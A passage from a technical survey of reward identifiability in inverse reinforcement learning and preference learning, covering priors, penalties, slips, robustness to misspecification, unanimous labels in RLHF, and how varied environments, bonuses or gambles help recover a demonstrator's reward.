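The problem disappears here if the observer sets A's reward to zero instead, because the threshold then affects only B. The paper also recommends choosing a reference action that is common in the data. In one of its simulations, the number of actions rose from 5 to 40 and the reference action's appearances fell from about 6,400 to 800. The mean squared error rose above 4 for an older method that learns a key quantity from the reference action alone, but stayed below 0.5 for the new method, which uses all actions.

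### Bounds, penalties and priors

An observer can also limit the reward directly. If all rewards must lie between −1 and 1, maximum likelihood assigns 1 to A and −1 to B, a gap of 2, even after seeing A chosen only once. If the demonstrator chose B by mistake once in 10,000 choices, the estimated gap would fall to 0.92.

A penalty on large gaps makes the estimate depend on the amount of data. With a penalty of λΔ, the observer minimizes

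n log(1 + exp(−Δ/τ)) + λΔ,

and the solution is

Δ = τ log(n/(λτ) − 1).

A quadratic penalty gives similar estimates but has no such simple formula. Another common correction adds 1/2 to each count, which gives τ log(2n + 1).

A Bayesian observer starts from a prior distribution over gaps and updates it. A record without mistakes removes most of the prior below τ log n and leaves its shape above that point almost unchanged. The average gap after the update therefore depends on how much weight the prior gives to gaps the data can't measure. For an exponential prior with mean m, much larger than τ, it is approximately

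m + τ log n + 0.58τ.

The next table gives the reported gap at τ = 0.1 when the demonstrator has always chosen A.

| Method | 100 choices | 10,000 choices | 1 million choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping at 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Maximum likelihood, rewards between −1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half a choice added to each count | 0.53 | 0.99 | 1.45 |
| Penalty of Δ | 0.69 | 1.15 | 1.61 |
| Penalty of Δ²/2 | 0.72 | 1.14 | 1.57 |
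| Average gap, rewards uniform between −1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.59 |
| Average gap, exponential prior with mean 1 | 1.50 | 1.96 | 2.42 |

The linear penalty and the exponential prior express the same assumption. The penalized estimate is the most probable gap after the update, and the last row is the average gap. An observer who has settled on a prior therefore still has to choose between 1.15 and 1.96.

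If the temperature falls while the number of choices stays fixed, the gaps estimated by clipping, added counts and both penalties shrink to zero. The bounded estimate stays at 2. The two Bayesian averages approach 0.67 and 1, which are the averages under the prior once the observer knows that A is better.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that, in some decision processes, a uniform prior on rewards between −1 and 1 makes one deterministic policy more likely to be optimal than another before the observer has seen any data. This prior can also favor some noisy policies. Lazzati and Metelli instead propose a uniform prior over rewards whose optimal values and advantages stay within chosen limits, which gives every deterministic policy the same weight.

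For noisy demonstrators, the paper proves the same result for all policies whose action probabilities are at least some p, provided that the limit on advantages is high enough. Under maximum causal entropy, this limit must be at least τ log(1/p). For Boltzmann rationality, the paper gives τ log(1/(|A|p)), which is too low. With two actions and p = 0.01, a demonstrator who takes B 1% of the time has an advantage gap of 4.6τ, but the paper's condition allows a limit as low as 3.9τ.

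### The average of the feasible set

Lazzati and Metelli use their prior to average over all rewards that fit the behavior, and call the result the reward centroid. They don't claim that the prior describes real demonstrators. Because a policy's total reward is linear in the reward function, the policy with the best average performance across these rewards is the best policy for the average reward.

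For a deterministic demonstrator, the centroid assigns reward 1 to the observed action in each visited state and 0 to every other action. To see why, decompose the reward into state values and gaps. Under the prior, the state values average zero and each gap is uniform between zero and the chosen limit, so every action other than the observed one has an average gap of half the limit. Rescaling turns these averages into 1 and 0. In a state the demonstrator never visits, each of the |A| actions is equally likely to be the best, so the algorithm assigns 1/|A| to all of them.

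In the earlier process with the actions "stay" and "switch", the centroid is the reward function that rewards the observed action. It gives both mistakes a gap of 1, although the true gaps were 0.9 and 1.9. The equal gaps come from the symmetry of the prior and contain no information about the demonstrator.

The centroid is easy to learn because it needs no rare events. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, for a deterministic demonstrator, their algorithm returns it exactly with probability at least 1 − δ after

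log(number of visited states/δ) / p_min

trajectories, where p_min is the smallest probability of reaching any of these states during a trajectory. Trajectories must have at least as many steps as the process has states. With ten visited states, the rarest of which appears in 1% of trajectories, 530 trajectories are enough for 95% confidence.

They also prove that, if the behavioral model is correct, any policy optimal for the centroid is optimal for the true reward in the same environment. This holds for noisy demonstrators too. Their centroid is, up to scale, the reward given by setting v = 0 in the formulas for compatible rewards. If the data lack an action, clipping is again needed to compute that centroid.

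### Degrees of compatibility

Instead of choosing one reward, *Reward Compatibility* grades every reward by how much the demonstrator would lose if that reward were the true one:

(best possible total reward) − (demonstrator's total reward).

The feasible set consists of the rewards with a score of zero. In the paper's example, a demonstrator chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. A reward that assigns 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup has a score of only 0.01. If the muffin is worth 0 instead, the score is 1. The feasible set excludes both rewards without distinguishing between them.

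The change occurs mainly because the feasible set can depend on a single choice. The paper's example is a one-step problem with S states, in which action 1 is worth the same unknown amount θ in every state and action 2 is worth nothing. If the demonstrator always takes action 1, any θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If it takes action 2 in just one state, only θ = 0 is feasible. An observer must therefore check all S states to find the feasible set. The paper proves that checking every state can be necessary even when the demonstrator is deterministic and the rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

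With 1,000 equally likely starting states, the one deviation changes the score by only θ/1,000. For processes that are linear in d known features, the paper gives an algorithm that classifies rewards as compatible or not. The number of samples it needs to learn the transitions depends on the task length, the desired accuracy and d, but not on the number of states.

Compatibility doesn't put an upper limit on the gap between two actions if the demonstrator never takes the worse one. If the demonstrator always takes A and the observer accepts scores up to 0.05, every gap from −0.05 upward is compatible. If the demonstrator takes B 1% of the time, a positive gap Δ has a score of 0.01Δ, so the compatible gaps run from −0.05 to 5. That upper limit depends on the observer's tolerance, and doubling the tolerance to 0.1 would raise it to 10.

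The paper also covers demonstrators whose loss lies in a known range. If B makes up 1% of the choices and the loss is between 0.005 and 0.05, then either A is better by a gap of 0.5 to 5, or B is slightly better than A. If the data show only A, the loss is zero whenever the gap is positive, so an observer who assumes a loss of at least 0.005 would have to conclude that B is better.

### Slips

So far, every B in the data reflected the demonstrator's values. Suppose instead that 1% of choices are slips, in which the demonstrator takes B by accident, whatever its value. An observer who ignores slips and applies the Boltzmann formula at τ = 0.1 gets these results from unlimited data:

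| True gap | Probability of B without slips | Probability of B with slips | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.0067 | 0.017 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.000045 | 0.010 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.010 | 0.46 |

With a slip rate of s, the inferred gap can't exceed τ log((1 − s)/s), and more data only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. For s = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the usual 95% interval after 10,000 choices runs from about 0.44 to 0.48, whether the true gap is 1 or 5. The ceiling is proportional to τ, so at τ = 0.01 it is 0.046. If τ falls but slips don't become rarer, every large gap therefore appears to shrink.

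An observer who knows the slip rate exactly can subtract it, but this takes far more data. The deliberate mistakes now have to stand out against the random variation in the number of slips. For a standard error of σ, the number of choices needed is about

(τ²/σ²) s exp(2Δ/τ),

with twice the usual exponent. For a gap of 1 and a standard error of 0.1, this is about 5 million choices, compared with 22,000 without slips. If the slip rate is unknown, the same data fit any gap from 0.46 upward, because a larger gap only means that more of the Bs were slips.

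With three actions, slips can reverse the order of the gaps. In the choice among A, B and C, the true gaps are 1 for B and 1.5 for C. If slips go to B and C equally often, the inferred gap is 0.53 for both. If 0.9% of choices slip to C and 0.1% to B, for example because C's button is next to A's, the inferred gaps are 0.69 for B and 0.47 for C.

The centroid algorithm for deterministic demonstrators is even more fragile because it gives a reward of 1 to every action that appears in the data. If the demonstrator chooses B once by accident, A and B get the same reward.

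### Robustness to small errors in the model

Skalse and Abate study how errors in the behavioral model affect the inferred reward. Let f be the model the observer assumes and g the demonstrator's actual model, both functions from rewards to policies. They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if

1. whenever f(r₁) = g(r₂), the rewards r₁ and r₂ are at most ε apart,
2. f can produce every policy that g can produce,
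3. whenever f(r₁) = f(r₂), the rewards r₁ and r₂ are at most ε apart, and
4. f and g are different.

In the first condition, r₁ is the inferred reward and r₂ is the true one. A model g is a δ-perturbation of f if it differs from f but its policy is within δ of f's policy for every reward. For example, adding slips to f at a rate of 1% gives a δ-perturbation with δ = 0.01 in total variation. The model f is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if it is ε-robust to misspecification with every δ-perturbation that satisfies the second condition.

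Skalse and Abate prove that a model f is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if and only if any two rewards more than ε apart have policies more than δ apart under f. They also show that no continuous model meets this condition for any ε < 1 and δ > 0, because very different rewards can produce almost identical policies. This holds for their standard reward distance and any policy distance that becomes arbitrarily small when the Euclidean distance does.

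Low temperatures cause another failure, which doesn't depend on near-indifference. At τ = 0.1, a reward with gaps of 1 and 1.5 is 0.44 away from a reward with gaps of 2 and 0.9, but their policies differ by only 0.00012. The Boltzmann model at this temperature is therefore not 0.4-robust to perturbations of 0.001. In the three-action example, slips that go equally to B and C move the inferred reward 0.17 away from the true one, and the uneven slips move it 0.32 away. With only two actions, this distance doesn't show the error, because it is zero for rewards that differ only in size.

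The observer can still learn which action is best despite some kinds of slips. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality is guaranteed to recover the correct optimal actions if and only if the true model gives every action positive probability and the most probable actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator still meets these conditions if its slips are spread evenly over all actions, but not if they always go to B, because they can then reverse a near-tie. For example, if A is better by 0.001 at τ = 0.1, slips to B at a rate of 1% lower A's probability from 0.5025 to 0.4975.

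To recover the correct ranking of all policies, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong only about the temperature, which may depend on the reward. The same holds for an observer who assumes maximum causal entropy. In the two-action choice, a demonstrator with a gap of 5 and 1% slips behaves exactly like one without slips at a temperature of about 1.09, so the observer still recovers the ranking. With three actions, usually no single temperature reproduces the effect of slips. An observer who assumes optimal behavior is not robust to any misspecification, whether the aim is to recover the optimal actions or the full ranking.

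Two further theorems concern the environment rather than the demonstrator's noise:

- If a behavioral model is invariant to S′-redistribution, and the observer assumes transition probabilities P₁ when the true ones are P₂ ≠ P₁, the model is not ε-robust for any ε < 0.5. This holds whichever transition probabilities and discount factor the reward distance uses.
- If a behavioral model is invariant to potential shaping, and the observer assumes a discount factor γ₁ when the true one is γ₂ ≠ γ₁, the model is again not ε-robust for any ε < 0.5. This holds whichever discount factor the distance uses, as long as the choice of action affects the next state somewhere.

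Both apply to optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators, however small the error in the parameter. The first relies on rewards that depend on the next state, and Skalse and Abate note that it may fail for rewards of the form r(s,a).

A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator illustrates the reason for the second. If the true discount factor is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.91, then even an observer who guesses every state value correctly gets each reward wrong by 0.01 times the expected value of the next state. If two actions lead to states whose values differ by 1,000, the estimated difference between their rewards is off by 10, which can be much more than the gap.

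### Unanimous preference labels

Developers who train language models on human preferences have the same problem of missing mistakes. They often collect only one label for each pair of responses, so the labels for a pair are always unanimous. The usual Bradley–Terry model is the Boltzmann model for comparisons, with rewards measured in units of τ. Under this model, unanimous labels give no finite estimate of the reward difference d between the two responses. Ten unanimous labels for a pair show only that d is at least about 1.05, with 95% confidence.

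If nothing else limits the difference, the length of training determines it. The loss for the pair is log(1 + exp(−d)), so gradient descent in small steps increases d at a rate of 1/(1 + exp(d)). Starting from zero, after a training time of t (the number of steps times the step size), d satisfies

exp(d) + d = t + 1.

The difference is 4.57 at t = 100 and 9.21 at t = 10,000, so stopping early has much the same effect as a clipping threshold. In a real reward model, d also depends on what the network has learned from other pairs.

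Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. At its optimum, the log odds between two responses differ from those of the starting model by d/β, where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If d is infinite, the probability of the worse response goes to zero however large β is. Azar and colleagues (2023) made this criticism in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and proposed using the preference probability in place of its log odds. The probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty still has an effect when labels are unanimous.

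Researchers developed the Bradley–Terry model for human choices, and it may not make sense for labels from a language model. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead treats such labels as noiseless. This avoids inventing a noise level, but noiseless comparisons don't determine the size of a reward difference.

Near-unanimous labels also weaken guarantees about how much data a learner needs. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) notes that all earlier bounds for the class of algorithms it studies grow exponentially with the range of the reward. One response is often clearly better than another, which implies a very large range under the Bradley–Terry model and makes the bounds useless. The paper presents the first algorithm that avoids this exponential growth, which earlier researchers had suspected was unavoidable.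 It also argues that the growth comes from the older algorithms themselves, not just from how they were analyzed.

The choice of comparisons can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose two responses differ by 10 in reward and the observer wants to estimate that difference with a standard error of 0.5. Comparing them directly takes about 88,000 labels. If three other responses divide the difference into four steps of 2.5, comparing adjacent responses takes about 900 labels in total. With steps of a fixed size, the number of labels grows with the square of the total difference instead of exponentially.

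A learner who only wants to find good responses doesn't need to measure large reward differences. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, study a learner who repeatedly picks two options and sees which one a person prefers. They bound its regret, the total reward lost by picking worse options, without the usual unfavorable dependence on a constant κ. In work on logistic models, κ is conventionally the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) for a choice probability p, which grows exponentially with the reward range. They conclude that preferences can be as statistically efficient as direct observations of the reward. This is plausible because a few labels are enough to reject a much worse option, and confusing two nearly equal options adds little regret.

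*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) lists results on how many comparisons are needed to recover the rewards themselves. These results go back to 2012 and now extend to neural networks. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) instead measures how often a learned reward puts two responses in the right order. By this standard, an estimation error matters only if it is larger than the margin between the responses. The paper credits Pukdee and colleagues (2026) with showing that the amount of data needed depends on this margin and on how well the comparisons connect the responses.

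## Where the lost information matters and how other environments restore it

Every reward in the optimal-action class makes the same actions optimal in the demonstrator's environment. A program that maximizes any of these rewards there behaves at least as well as the demonstrator, even without knowing the size of the gaps.

This objection is correct if the environment doesn't change. An observer who only wants good behavior there doesn't need to know the reward, because copying an optimal demonstrator works just as well. Villin and colleagues simulated demonstrators under ten different dynamics (starting states and transition probabilities). When all ten revealed the same information about the reward, imitation remained competitive with reward learning.

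The objection fails if the environment changes, or if the program can't do what the demonstrator did.

### When the best action disappears

Suppose a demonstrator has been choosing among A, B and C at τ = 0.1, and then A becomes unavailable. The table compares two rewards from earlier, one in which B and C have gaps of 1 and 1.5, and one in which they have gaps of 2 and 0.9.

| Choice | Gaps of 1 and 1.5 | Gaps of 2 and 0.9 |
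|---|---|---|
| Probability of A while it is available | 0.99995 | 0.99988 |
| Probability of B without A | 0.993 | 0.00002 |
| Probability of C without A | 0.007 | 0.99998 |

The total variation distance between the two policies is 0.00012 while A is available and 0.993 once it is removed. A program that has inferred the wrong reward will then choose the wrong action, losing 0.5 in reward if the true gaps are 1 and 1.5, and 1.1 if they are 2 and 0.9.

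Even 10,000 choices with A available may not distinguish the two rewards. The demonstrator has a 63% chance of taking A every time if the gaps are 1 and 1.5, and a 29% chance if they are 2 and 0.9. A single choice with A unavailable identifies the correct reward more than 99% of the time.

Economists have the same problem when they predict the effects of a new policy. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's critique of economic models, which is that people's decision rules change when policy does, so patterns in old data may not continue. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a tax on financial transactions. To predict its effect, an economist has to know investors' trading preferences, not just how they traded before the tax.

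### When the dynamics change

A noisy demonstrator's exact policy would have been enough to choose between B and C, because it determines both gaps. If the transition probabilities change, even this policy may not be enough, because it determines the reward only up to potential shaping.

In the process with two states and the actions "stay" and "switch", the true reward gives the demonstrator 1 whenever it stays in state 2. A second reward, which penalizes each mistake by its gap, produces the same noisy policy. Suppose the two actions swap effects in state 1, so that "stay" leads to state 2 and "switch" leaves the state unchanged. Under the true reward, the best action in state 1 is now "stay", which is worth 9. The second reward still penalizes "stay" by 0.9 and doesn't penalize "switch". A program that maximizes the second reward will therefore keep choosing "switch" in state 1, remain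 there forever and receive no true reward.

If the observer also sees the demonstrator in the changed process, the problem disappears. A reward that fits both policies must differ from the true one by a change that counts as shaping in both versions. Let w be the potential for this change in the old version and u the potential in the new one. The transitions from state 2 are the same in both, so

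0.1 w(2) = 0.1 u(2) and w(2) − 0.9 w(1) = u(2) − 0.9 u(1),

and therefore u = w. Staying in state 1 then requires

w(1) − 0.9 w(1) = w(1) − 0.9 w(2),

so w(1) = w(2). The only remaining freedom is to add the same constant to every reward. No demonstration can remove this freedom, because adding c to every reward is the same as shaping with v = c/(1 − γ) in any environment.

Cao and colleagues prove that a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator's policies in two environments with the same states, actions and rewards determine the reward up to a constant if constants are the only reward changes that count as shaping in both environments. The environments can differ in transition probabilities, discount factors or both. The same condition works for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, since their policies leave the same ambiguity about the reward.

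Rolland and colleagues turn this condition into a calculation and show that it is necessary as well as sufficient. For each action, write the transition probabilities in the two environments as matrices P₁ and P₂, place I − γ₁P₁ next to I − γ₂P₂, and stack the results for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank

2|S| − 1.

The columns in the left half of the matrix span all shaping changes in one environment, and those in the right half span all shaping changes in the other. Each set has |S| dimensions, so the dimension of their overlap is 2|S| minus the rank of the matrix. If the rank is 2|S| − 1, the overlap has one dimension, which corresponds to adding a constant to the reward.

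Two environments can satisfy the rank condition even if they differ only modestly. In a 100-cell grid, Rolland and colleagues gave each move a fixed chance of going to a random neighboring cell. The condition held for two environments where this chance was 20% and 40%, respectively. It also held when the environments had the same transitions and differed only in their discount factors.

Observing the demonstrator under a second discount factor identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when the demonstrator's actions have enough influence on the next state. For every non-constant function of the next state, there must be some state where the function's expected value depends on the action. The process with "stay" and "switch" meets this condition, so a patient and an impatient demonstrator with the same reward would together be enough to identify it.

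### What more environments can't reveal

Some rewards remain unidentifiable no matter how many noisy demonstrators the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove this for processes in which part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else. Adding a reward for sunny days doesn't change anyone's behavior, because their actions can't affect the weather.

This ambiguity is harmless as long as the weather stays beyond the program's control. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward inferred from several environments leads to optimal behavior in a new one if and only if a demonstration there would reveal nothing further about the reward. In a 400-state grid where wind pushes the agent, demonstrations under four different wind distributions were enough to predict behavior under new ones. Further demonstrations added nothing, although the reward was still not identifiable.

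Adding another environment also doesn't remove the need to see rare actions, because the calculation uses τ times the logarithm of each action's probability. In the two-state process at τ = 0.1, the demonstrator leaves state 2 about once in 180 million visits, both before and after the change in state 1. The two exact policies determine the reward for leaving, but no realistic amount of data would be enough to estimate it.

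The linear equations can amplify the remaining errors. Cao and colleagues note that the result is stable only if the equations are well conditioned, which they measure by the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest. They use the second smallest because the constant makes the smallest always zero. If two environments are almost the same, this ratio is large, and small errors in the policies become large errors in the reward.

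Hao and colleagues transfer a reward from a single environment to another. They settle the free number in each state by fixing the average reward that a chosen "anchor" policy would earn there. Their error bounds require a limit, for every action, on the ratio of the anchor's probability of taking it to the demonstrator's. If the anchor chooses A and B with equal probability, and B has a gap of 1 at τ = 0.1, the ratio for B is already about 11,000.

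### Why a finite number of optimal policies is not enough

Observing an optimal demonstrator in two environments is generally not enough to identify the reward. No finite number of environments is enough if every state in each one has a single best action. In each such environment, the compatible rewards form an open cone, because the optimal actions stay the same when the reward is multiplied by a positive constant or when any of its entries changes by a small enough amount.

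The intersection of finitely many open cones is an open cone. It contains the true reward, so it also contains every reward within some small distance of it. If the reward has at least three values to determine, some of these nearby rewards cannot be obtained from the true one by multiplying by a positive factor and adding a constant.

If an optimal demonstrator takes A in the three-action choice, and then takes B when A is removed, the observer learns that C has a larger gap than B. This halves the compatible arc on the circle of reward directions, from 120 to 60 degrees. The largest distance between two compatible rewards falls from about 0.87 to 0.5 on Skalse and Abate's scale. Removing other actions reveals nothing more, because the observer already knows the order of all three.

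The observer would learn more from an exact tie, because it gives an equation between rewards instead of an inequality. A fixed list of environments will contain an exact tie only by luck, but an observer who can adjust the environment can get as close to a tie as they like.

### Finding the point where the demonstrator switches

Suppose an optimal demonstrator prefers A to C, and the observer offers a bonus x for taking C. The demonstrator switches to C once x exceeds the difference in reward between A and C, so the observer can measure that difference by finding the switching point, even if the demonstrator never makes a mistake.

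If the gap is known to lie between 0 and 2, the observer can start with a bonus of 1 and halve the remaining range with each answer. For a gap of 0.9, the search goes like this:

| Query | Bonus for C | Choice | Remaining range for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | C | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | A | 0.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | A | 0.75 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.875 | A | 0.875 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.9375 | C | 0.875 to 0.9375 |
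| 10 | 0.9004 | C | 0.8984 to 0.9004 |

After ten queries, the compatible gaps still form an open interval, but it is 2/2¹⁰ wide, or just under 0.002, and each further query halves it. The bonus also fixes the scale, so if the observer pays it in dollars, the gap is measured in dollars.

The search can fail if the demonstrator makes mistakes. If it takes A by accident in the first query, the observer wrongly concludes that the gap is between 1 and 2, and the search ends just above 1. Repeating each query and using the majority answer makes this less likely.

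Bonuses help with Boltzmann noise too. A bonus close to the gap makes the demonstrator choose almost evenly, and each choice then provides information of about 1/(4τ²). The standard error after n choices is therefore about

2τ/√n.

With a bonus at τ = 0.1, 400 choices give a standard error of 0.01 for the gap. Without the bonus, an observer needs 22,000 choices to reach a standard error of 0.1 when the gap is 1. With the bonus, the number of choices needed no longer grows exponentially as the temperature falls, and a lower temperature makes the gap easier to measure.

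### Replacing bonuses with gambles

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) show that an observer who can change the environment but not the reward can recover an optimal demonstrator's reward up to scale and a constant. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the observer sees the demonstrator's complete policy in each environment.

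Amin and Singh separate two causes of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity comes from the choice of units and zero point, and no experiment can remove it. Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards fit the behavior seen in the environments tried so far but would lead to different behavior in another environment. To remove representational ambiguity, Amin and Singh rescale every reward so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. They prove that two rewards have the same optimal policies in every possible environment if and only if they are equal after this rescaling. The rescaling doesn't apply if all states have the same reward.

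If the observer can choose any transition probabilities, the method has two stages:

1. The observer groups the states into pairs and lets the demonstrator either stay in its current state or move to the other one in the pair. The demonstrator's choice reveals which of the two is better. Each environment tests all pairs at once and eliminates half of the candidates for the best state. The observer finds the worst state in the same way.
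2. In every other state, the demonstrator can stay forever or accept a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. It accepts if the gamble's average reward is higher than that of staying. The observer adjusts α separately for each state and halves the remaining range each time.

The number of environments needed is of order log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the tolerance. For 100 states and a tolerance of 0.01, seven environments are enough to find the best state, seven more to find the worst, and another seven to place the others between them.

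No real observer has this much control over an environment. Amin and Singh therefore also consider an observer who must choose from a limited set, such as mazes with movable walls. In one example, the demonstrator heads for square x when it is close, but prefers square y if x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. Distance serves the same purpose as the bonus. If the discount factor is 0.8 and the other squares are worth nothing, the preference for y implies that y is worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, times as much as x.

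For such limited sets, they propose a greedy rule in which the observer always picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of the remaining rewards, whatever the demonstrator does. If the best possible strategy rules out a volume V* with n environments, the greedy rule comes within ε of V* with n log(V*/ε) environments.

One experiment used a grid of 100 squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth 0. With a single maze, even the best of many standard estimates of these values was off by more than 5 for at least one square.

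*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a follow-up, studies how well an observer can generalize to new tasks. It notes that even a human who actively tries to reveal their reward to a program can't remove the ambiguity if the two share only one task.

### When the variation is random

The observer may not control the variation. Suppose a random bonus between 0 and 2 appears each time an optimal demonstrator chooses between A and C. After n choices, the gap between the largest bonus the demonstrator rejected and the smallest it accepted is about 4/n. Narrowing this gap to 0.01 takes about 400 random bonuses, whereas an observer who could choose the bonuses would need only eight.

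Random variation also explains why less noise never makes learning harder in the problem Hsu and Mazumdar study, where the observer learns the relative weights of several features from random pairs of options. Some of these pairs are always nearly tied. In their model, the difference in value between two options follows a standard normal distribution, and they show that a demonstrator at temperature τ picks the worse option in at most a fraction 0.8τ of pairs. Mistakes therefore become rare only in proportion to the temperature. At τ = 0.1 this limit is 8%, whereas a demonstrator who always faces a difference of 1 makes a mistake 0.0045% of the time.

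The same fact explains why the number of choices needed falls in proportion to the temperature τ when τ is between the target error ε and 1. About a fraction τ of the pairs are close enough to a tie to be informative, and each of these provides roughly 1/τ² of information about the weights. The average information per choice is therefore about 1/τ, so reaching an error of ε takes about τ/ε² choices for each feature. Once τ is below ε, noise hardly matters, and the observer can choose the weights that mispredict the fewest choices.

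At zero temperature, random variation reveals the relative weights of the reward but not its scale. A bonus in known units would reveal the scale. Hsu and Mazumdar know of fast algorithms that need close to the minimum number of choices, but only for high temperatures and for a temperature of exactly zero. Whether such algorithms exist for temperatures in between is an open question.

### Choosing among available environments

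Villin and colleagues study an observer who can choose from a finite set of dynamics and wants a reward that works in all of them. The demonstrator acts with maximum-causal-entropy noise, and its reward is a weighted sum of known features. This setting fits a robotics laboratory that can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled person for each demonstration.

In the warm-up phase of their method, the observer cycles through all the dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward. After that, the observer always picks the dynamics expected to add the most to what earlier demonstrations have revealed. The method estimates this by comparing the Hessian for each candidate with the sum of the Hessians for the dynamics already used. A candidate scores highly if its demonstrations would be informative in a direction where the reward is still uncertain.

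The guarantee concerns a program that optimizes the inferred reward in whichever of the available dynamics is worst for it. With N demonstrations in total, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the program's loss is at most of order

d⋆ d_U / N,

where d_U is the number of directions in which the available dynamics can reveal the reward, and d⋆ is an effective dimension that also accounts for random transitions. The number of available dynamics affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. If the observer only cycled through the dynamics, the corresponding bound would contain their number in place of d_U. For dynamics outside the set, there is an additional error that more demonstrations can't reduce, because it comes from directions that none of the available dynamics reveal.

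The benefit in simulations depended on how varied the dynamics were. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 new dynamics after 100 demonstrations. In one training set, all pairs of dynamics differed to a similar degree, and in the other, some pairs differed much more than others.

| Method | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without a warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
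| Active choice after a warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Cycling through the dynamics | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Reward learned under one of the dynamics | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Imitation under one of the dynamics | 0.151 | 0.200 |

Seeing several dynamics helped in both cases, but choosing them carefully made a large difference only in the uneven set.

The largest saving came in a test with 100 small mazes, where active choice needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100 demonstrations. This was the version without a warm-up, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

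The method often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same. Such a maze creates ties, as does a bonus that exactly cancels a gap, and choices near a tie are the most informative.

Villin and colleagues ran their simulations at a temperature of 0.05 and assumed that the observer knew this value. At this temperature, with 100 steps per demonstration, the theoretical condition for ending the warm-up would require more than a million demonstrations. They acknowledge that the condition is conservative, and they instead set the warm-up to a third of the available demonstrations.

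The theory excludes deterministic demonstrators, and for nearly deterministic ones the required warm-up can grow exponentially as the temperature τ falls. During the warm-up, the observer must collect a minimum amount of information in every identifiable direction, and this minimum grows at least in proportion to 1/τ. If an action has a gap of at least Δ under all the available dynamics, each demonstration provides at most order exp(−Δ/τ)/τ information about its reward. Choosing among the dynamics avoids this exponential growth only if at least one of them makes the gap small.
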